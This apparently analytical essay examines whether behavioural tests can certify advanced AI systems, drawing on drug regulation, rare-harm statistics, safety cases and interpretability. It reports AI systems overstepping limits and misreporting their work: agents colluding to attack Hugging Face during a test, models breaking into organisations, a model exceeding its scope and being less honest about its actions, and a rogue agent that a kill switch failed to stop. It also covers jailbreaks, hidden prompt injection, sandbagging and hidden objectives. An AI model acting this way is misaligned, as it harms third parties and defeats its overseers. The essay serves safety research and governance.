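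It can also be unclear which track record to use. When a doctor and an AI system disagree, reliabilism suggests trusting whichever is more reliable. But *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer can depend on the level of comparison. The system might be right for 95% of all patients and the doctor for 90%, while the doctor does better with patients over 80. For an 85-year-old, someone using the overall figures would trust the system, even though the doctor is more reliable for patients of that age.

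### Why should a good record continue?

Durán himself says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from other people. Given one photo of each kind, it could pick out the criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the two original sets of photos did differ in some way. But no accepted theory of crime implies that faces reveal criminality, and critics suspected that the network was detecting smiles. Durán therefore counts links to established science among the signs of reliability, which is part of what Stanovsky and colleagues ask for.

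Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, considers a network that detects Covid-19 from X-rays, partly by using the empty space above patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between the infected and uninfected patients in its training data. Vandenburgh argues that even if the network is usually right, a hospital that relies on it doesn't know that its answers are right, just as someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Knowledge requires an answer that could not easily have been wrong. The hospital could test for this problem without understanding the network, by cropping the X-rays and seeing whether the answers change, but someone would first have to suspect that the network was using the space above the shoulders.

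A track record can also stop being reliable because people act on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive. London replies that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care, and that nobody had validated the network for the second task. He is right, but doctors could tell the two tasks apart only because they knew why the patients with asthma were surviving.

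An eighth condition therefore seems necessary, though a weaker one than Stanovsky and colleagues propose. Somebody must have a reason to expect the record to continue, which is close to the bridge assumption that Liu requires. A theory of how the system works can supply that reason, but drug regulators often manage with less. For lithium, they know that the tablets stay the same, that the kidneys remove the drug, and that people's bodies will work much the same way next year. An assessor without even this knowledge can keep sampling real use at random, but the results support only short forecasts. A wrong forecast is then tolerable only if somebody can still correct the failure.

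## Do advanced AI systems meet those conditions?

A narrow AI system, such as the eye-screening program IDx-DR, can come close to meeting the seven conditions. The most advanced models are harder to assess because people use the same model to draft letters, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. These models meet some of the conditions in ordinary conversations, but far fewer when they act by themselves or when a rare failure would be disastrous.

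### Do the tests resemble use?

A general-purpose model has no fixed operational profile, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, mostly aren't designed to match everyday use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a large public collection of conversations. On a measure of shared wording, where 1 means identical, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real questions. The benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, so this difference isn't necessarily a defect, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

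Developers can do better because they have records of real conversations, which they can replay with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses such replays to forecast how often the company's models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4 the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses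 its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replays and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

The replayed conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded conversations from business accounts or programming tools and conversations with attached files.

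Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are harder to replay because each action affects what happens next. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents. When this model had a copy of the relevant code and a database of past responses, another program could hardly distinguish the imitations from real records. But agents in use will also encounter situations that nobody has recorded. The tests are therefore fairly representative of ordinary conversations, but much less representative of agents doing new kinds of work.

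### Does the system stay the same?

A developer can freeze a model's parameters and make thousands of identical copies. But the product people use changes much more often, because developers replace models, rewrite the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and connect new tools. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this week-to-week variation.

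Some agents also keep notes from one session and use them in later ones, so two copies of the same model may behave differently after a month. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a false or malicious note can influence an agent long after the conversation that produced it. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, and they don't claim to know how common this is.

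Even a model that is no longer being updated may treat nearly identical requests differently. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes in wording or formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Developers could meet this condition by freezing the model, its instructions and its tools together, and repeating the tests after every change. Retesting an AI system is much easier than retesting a drug, because nobody has to recruit patients. But a five-year certificate, like those for security chips, would soon cover a product that hardly anyone used.

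### Strategic behaviour and attackers

Advanced models clearly fail the third condition. Many can tell when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. Plenty of people also try to make them misbehave.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. On some newer models, this takes its experts hours instead of minutes. Safeguards can therefore raise the attack potential needed to defeat them, as certification does for a bank card, but the results don't support a claim that nobody can get past them.

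A model that refuses a harmful request may comply if it is asked again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

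Kasneci and Kasneci describe how an attacker can redirect an agent without talking to it, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. This works because models don't reliably separate the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow.

Testers can learn more by imitating skilled attackers than by running a benchmark. Suppose a team's methods break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries to break a new model and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

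(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9

Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But the team can learn its success rate only by trying its methods on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results. The calculation also fails if the new model hides behaviour that the known unsafe one showed openly.

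### How many tests would a one-in-a-million harm need?

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million prompts takes

3/10^-6 = 3 million

independent tests without a failure. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. The table assumes two billion prompts a day:

| Harm rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Harms per day at that rate |
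|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2 |

The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, so even the largest is over 1,400 times too small to show that a model answers fewer than one in a million prompts harmfully. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, that shows only that its harm rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 174.

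Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to cause harm at a rate of p or at half that rate. After n clean tests, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

If p is 1 in 100, 520 clean tests reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If p is 1 in 1,000, they reduce it only to 44%, and if p is 1 in a million, the probability stays close to 50%.

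A large developer could plausibly run three million tests. At two billion prompts a day, users send that many in just over two minutes, and OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations for its forecasts. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify against harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, but this assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts, which a large developer can exceed.

The harder problem is that someone or something has to judge every answer. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, three million tests would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. Benchmarks also tend to contain many variations on the same prompt. With 25 variations of each and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number of tests needed rises by a factor of roughly

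1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

or to about 10 million. OpenAI says its own method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Estimating rare harms with fewer tests

Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test, but every method needs an extra assumption or leaves something out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one, and then look at how the highest likelihood rises as the sample of prompts grows.

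If the worst prompt causes harm with probability 10^-k, their method assumes that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the sample grows tenfold. In this imaginary example, it shrinks by a quarter:

| Prompts | k | Probability that the worst one causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

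When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to two billion means extrapolating by a factor of two million. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers can change the prompts they use.

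Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make it unsafe, sample answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, they count that answer as 1/5,000 of a failure. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But each estimate is for a single request, and harmless rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

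*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also covers one prompt at a time. The method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, so the method can prove that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe.

Another approach divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 1 in 10 prompts produces a long answer, 1 in 10 of those a longer one, and so on, six steps lead to an event with a probability of

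0.1^6 = 1 in a million

*SCARCE* (2026) gives formulas for how many tests this approach saves. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate directly takes about 100 million tests, while six steps of 1,000 tests take 6,000 in total. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They warn that the results don't show how often this happens in actual use, because a program assembled the prompts from fragments of words. The approach also needs a scale of partial failures. Answer length provides one, but it is hard to say what would count as a partial failure when testing for hidden objectives.

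Levy and Perl propose a certificate for which a public authority would set a maximum failure rate and a range of inputs. Testers would vary inputs at random within that range to calculate an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate. The certificate would not cover attacks or inputs outside the range, and developers would have to renew it after any significant update.

Their example is an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, but they haven't certified a real one. To calculate the number of samples, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which for 99% confidence and a margin of error t requires

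n = ln(100)/(2t²)

To show that a rate is below 1 in a million, t must be at most 10^-6, which makes n about 2.3 trillion. The rule of three needs far fewer tests because it uses the fact that failures are rare.

Testing can therefore show that common harms occur at an acceptably low rate. To show the same for rare catastrophes, testers would need a longer record without a catastrophe than anyone has collected, or an extrapolation that nobody has checked at that scale.

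### When the test itself causes harm

A chatbot's mistake often affects one person, who can ignore or correct it, while an agent's mistake can delete data or change who has access to a system. Failures may also be hard to notice, because a wrong answer can look plausible and, as Kasneci and Kasneci argue, people check less carefully after many good answers. Copies of a model share its flaws, so an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause errors in others.

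In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Because the agents were communicating, the test was statistically closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent ones.

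The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

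Korzekwa (2023) warned of this kind of problem in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. Product safety rules are usually designed for products that do most of their harm after release. A faulty brake line hardly threatens the public until the car is on the road, but a capable AI system might cause harm outside its test environment before its developer decides whether to release it. The incidents of 2026 support this argument, since a certificate required only before sale would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

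The argument is weaker when AI is compared with medicine, because regulators also control drug trials. TGN1412 injured six men in a trial before it went on sale, and regulators responded by changing how investigators give first doses. But those men, unlike Hugging Face, had agreed to take part, and the drug could not spread to anyone else. For agents that can reach other people's computers, the condition that failures be limited, noticed and reversible has already gone unmet during testing.

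### Does monitoring lead to repair?

Developers that run models on their own computers have an advantage over drug regulators. They can search usage records for problems without waiting for a doctor to suspect one, and they can withdraw a faulty version from every user at once.

A developer may see only part of the harm its model causes. For example, it can find out that someone asked for help with a poison, but not what that person did next. OpenAI also warns that detecting some misbehaviour depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and that future models may reveal less in it. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy that the company can't recall.

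The law has begun to require incident reports. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's definition of such an incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a break-in that injures nobody may not count. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

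These duties resemble the early stages of pharmacovigilance. Monitoring can work very well when the developer hosts the model, looks for the right problem and acts on it, but it can't lead to a recall if anyone can copy the model.

### Who can refuse?

Neither American nor EU law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about such models, have experts test them, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers are closer to NHTSA's power to order recalls than to the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market. China requires security assessments for some public AI services, but according to Levy and Perl, its rules mainly concern services that could influence political opinion.

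The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before companies sell AI for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring. Most providers can assess their own systems, and the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later. In the United States, six large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

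Outside evaluators therefore still depend largely on developers for access, and they often have worse data. When OpenAI replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent records, which is close enough to be useful. Published results are less helpful. In nine public safety documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

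Developers can still refuse to release their own models, and at least one has. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release it, so this is evidence that behavioural tests can change a release decision. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it could have released the model without any American regulator's approval.

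### What behaviour can support

Developers can experiment on a model in ways no doctor can experiment on a patient. They can return a model to the exact state it was in before a mistake, change one word of the prompt, and run it again. They can repeat this 10,000 times and inspect the model's internal activity each time.

With these advantages, behavioural evidence can support useful claims as long as they are narrow. For example, it could support the claim that a model with a particular set of instructions and tools gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts like those users sent last month. Testing about 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finding no harmful answers would be enough, if the judge is reliable. The claim would need renewing as the prompts changed, and it would not cover someone trying to cause a failure.

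Comparing two models takes more testing. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A developer can still easily run that many.

Behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability or tendency, but they can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, that no attacker can get past its safeguards, or that it will never leave its test environment. OpenAI's tests gave the company good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But even if the model had stayed within its authorised scope in every test, the results would not have shown that it always would.

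## What is proposed where behavioural evidence falls short?

Four proposals are meant to address questions that behavioural tests leave open, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. Evaluators could look for evidence inside the model. Developers could be required to set out their whole argument that it is safe. A regulator could have the power to refuse a release. Developers could also release a model in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

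### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to spell out the limits of behavioural tests, so that a company could not cite good results as proof that its model has no hidden objective. They looked closely at seven laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on the largest models. Each relies on some safety claims that outside evaluators don't have enough access to check. They propose that evaluators who already test models under voluntary agreements should also receive mechanistic evidence from linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of the model before and after training.

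While a model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number h in a list by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Researchers adjust a probe's weights using labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, until the deceptive ones score higher. The probe can show that a model contains information about its own deception, but not that this information affects the model's behaviour.

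Activation patching can test whether a component of a model helps cause its behaviour. Researchers run the model on a request it refuses and on a similar one it answers. They then repeat the first run, but replace the activity of one component with its activity from the second. If the model now answers the request it had refused, that component helps cause the refusal.

Comparing the model before and after safety training also helps check whether a probe that seems to detect refusal is only detecting a subject, such as biological weapons. The model probably learned to recognise that subject before safety training, so such a probe should work about equally well on the earlier version. If the probe works only on the later version, it is more likely to be detecting something that safety training produced.

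In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated judges that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to its training documents, the judges gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite the experiment as evidence for methods that examine a model's internals. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much those methods contributed.

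They also cite a test of deception probes on an openly available Meta model, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. In some scenarios, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest answer, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the scenario. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

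Such a probe would still raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of a million answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 97% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 97 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. The probe can still be good enough for monitoring if a further check separates the real alarms from the false ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to inspect its models' internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

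Certifiers would need to know how often such a method misses a hidden objective. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and an internal test would flag 95% of models that have one and 5% of those that don't. If it didn't flag a model, the probability of a hidden objective would fall to

(0.1 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

But researchers can measure the 95% only on models whose objectives they already know, usually because they planted those objectives themselves. If the test caught half of the objectives that arise by accident, the probability would fall only to about 5.5%.

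Nobody has shown that these methods work on deception that researchers neither planted nor prompted. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research (the study of models' internal workings) at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such research won't reliably detect deceptive AI by itself, though it can add a useful layer of defence. A company could also train a model to produce favourable probe results. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and want all three kinds of evidence to agree before anyone relies on them.

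One proposal is a pilot in which a verifier sets minimum standards in advance, repeats the company's analyses inside secure hardware and publishes the result whatever it is. This is currently feasible for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. The pilot would cover only claims that a verifier can check on examples the company hasn't seen, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. Nobody can prepare examples of a hidden objective without knowing what it is, so the pilot would not directly test the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is the claim that most needs mechanistic evidence.

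### Safety cases

A safety case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies and governments could too.

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme, meaning that it could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They argued that to scheme, the model would need both stealth to match the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. As evidence that it lacked at least one of these abilities, they reported poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. This approach doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals, because a model that can't scheme is safe in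 this respect whatever its goals are.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the safety case. They praised it as unusually explicit but found basic information missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't specify what would invalidate the case, even though developers keep improving models' situational awareness to make them more useful.

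The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that got past ordinary checks, without anyone having to hide anything, and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A misaligned model with permission to make such changes might need only one bad change to do as much damage. The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

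Doubts like this limit how much confidence any test can justify. If an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that Gemini could cause severe harm without either ability, even perfect evidence that it lacked both would justify at most 80% confidence that it could not cause such harm. The actual evidence was much weaker. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not do the tasks in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

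The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had published it only as research. Some of the missing information might therefore exist elsewhere in the company.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. Under the guidelines,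 developers would track whether models recognise tests, and would set limits that block further training. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague outside the author's role would write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in each case. Several senior leaders would then review it, and any one of them could stop the run.

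A safety case can organise evidence but can't create it. Boeing's analysis of MCAS was also a structured argument, and it depended on a wrong assumption about pilots. Under OpenAI's guidelines, everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants to train the model. Outside assessors could help. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it gives less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

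### Approval before release

The FDA can require a company to test a drug and can then refuse to let the company sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination "approval regulation". They argue that the veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to test the way the regulator wants. Companies also want approval for their next product, so they have a lasting interest in keeping the regulator's trust.

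This works for drugs because the regulator can identify both the product and the company behind it. A drug is a particular molecule, and a company must register it before testing it on people. Researchers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials can measure those that are common enough. Selling an unapproved drug openly is also hard, partly because insurers and doctors generally deal only with recognised products.

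Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal that could be used to decide which models need approval. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The threshold would depend mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

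Another difference is that a failed drug does little harm if it stays in the laboratory, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases. Carpenter and Ezell think the regulator might be able to detect these runs, because they need huge data centres and few companies can afford them. Companies could still move to countries with weaker rules.

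The two biggest obstacles they see are enforcing the rules and measuring the risk. Drug regulators can count known harms in large samples, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. They don't consider these obstacles permanent. American law at first let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and did not add review before sale until the 1930s. But they warn that learning by experience is risky when the worst outcomes are hard to recover from.

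Approval would also be expensive and slow. Carpenter and Ezell say most of the cost comes from the required experiments, not the regulator's decision. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A ten-month review could also delay safety improvements, just as certification can delay a security patch. Approving certain changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI, would shorten the wait. But waiting is worthwhile only if the tests can detect the harm. If a deceptive model could pass them all, a ten-month review would delay its benefits without making it much safer.

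### Releasing a model in stages

Investigators give a new drug to a few people before they give it to many, and aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. Staged release applies both ideas to AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first test a model in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outsiders can use it. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

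Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks in the first stage, 10,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, and causes a certain harm once in 100,000 tasks. The chance that the harm has appeared by the end of the second stage is

1 − e^(−11,000/100,000) ≈ 10%

By the end of the third stage it is about 67%. If the developer notices the first case and stops, very few people suffer. If it had released the model to everyone at once, two billion daily prompts would have produced about 20,000 cases a day.

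OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which shows that a developer can act on what it finds at an early stage. The model exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, objects that this approach fixes problems only after they emerge. He argues that losing control of an AI system could do irreversible harm, worse than that of any nuclear meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

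Staged release works badly when the first failure does most of the damage or when harm stays hidden for a long time, as thalidomide's did. A model might plant a flaw in software that nobody notices until thousands of companies have installed the software. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the attack. A model with a hidden objective might also behave well until a later stage gives it wider access.

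The developer must also be able to stop the model, but Robinson cites an incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Promises to investigate after release are not enough either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A developer is more likely to finish a study if it needs the results to reach the next stage.

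### What each proposal would add

Most of the proposals would help advanced AI meet conditions that it now fails or only partly meets:

| Condition | What would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests sample the situations of use | Staged release, which adds real tasks at each stage | Situations that arise only with wider access |
| The system stays the same | Approval of significant changes | Control over changes that customers make |
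| It does not respond strategically to tests, and nobody is searching for its failures | Internal evidence of test recognition or deception | Proof that the methods work on deception nobody planted, and protection against attackers |
| Testing can demonstrate the tolerable failure rate | Staged release, which needs only short forecasts | Evidence about harms too severe to allow even once |
| Failures are limited, noticed and reversible | Sandboxes, small early stages and internal monitoring | A remedy for escaped or stolen models |
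| Monitoring leads to withdrawal or repair | A binding power to withdraw the model | A way to recall published parameters |
| The assessor is independent and can refuse | Approval by a regulator | Tests good enough to show when to refuse |

Safety cases are not in the table because they mainly contribute to the eighth condition, a reason to expect a good record to continue. DeepMind's reason was that severe harm would require abilities Gemini lacked. Because the company had written this reason down, six outsiders working one day a week could find the CrowdStrike example and use it to challenge that reason.
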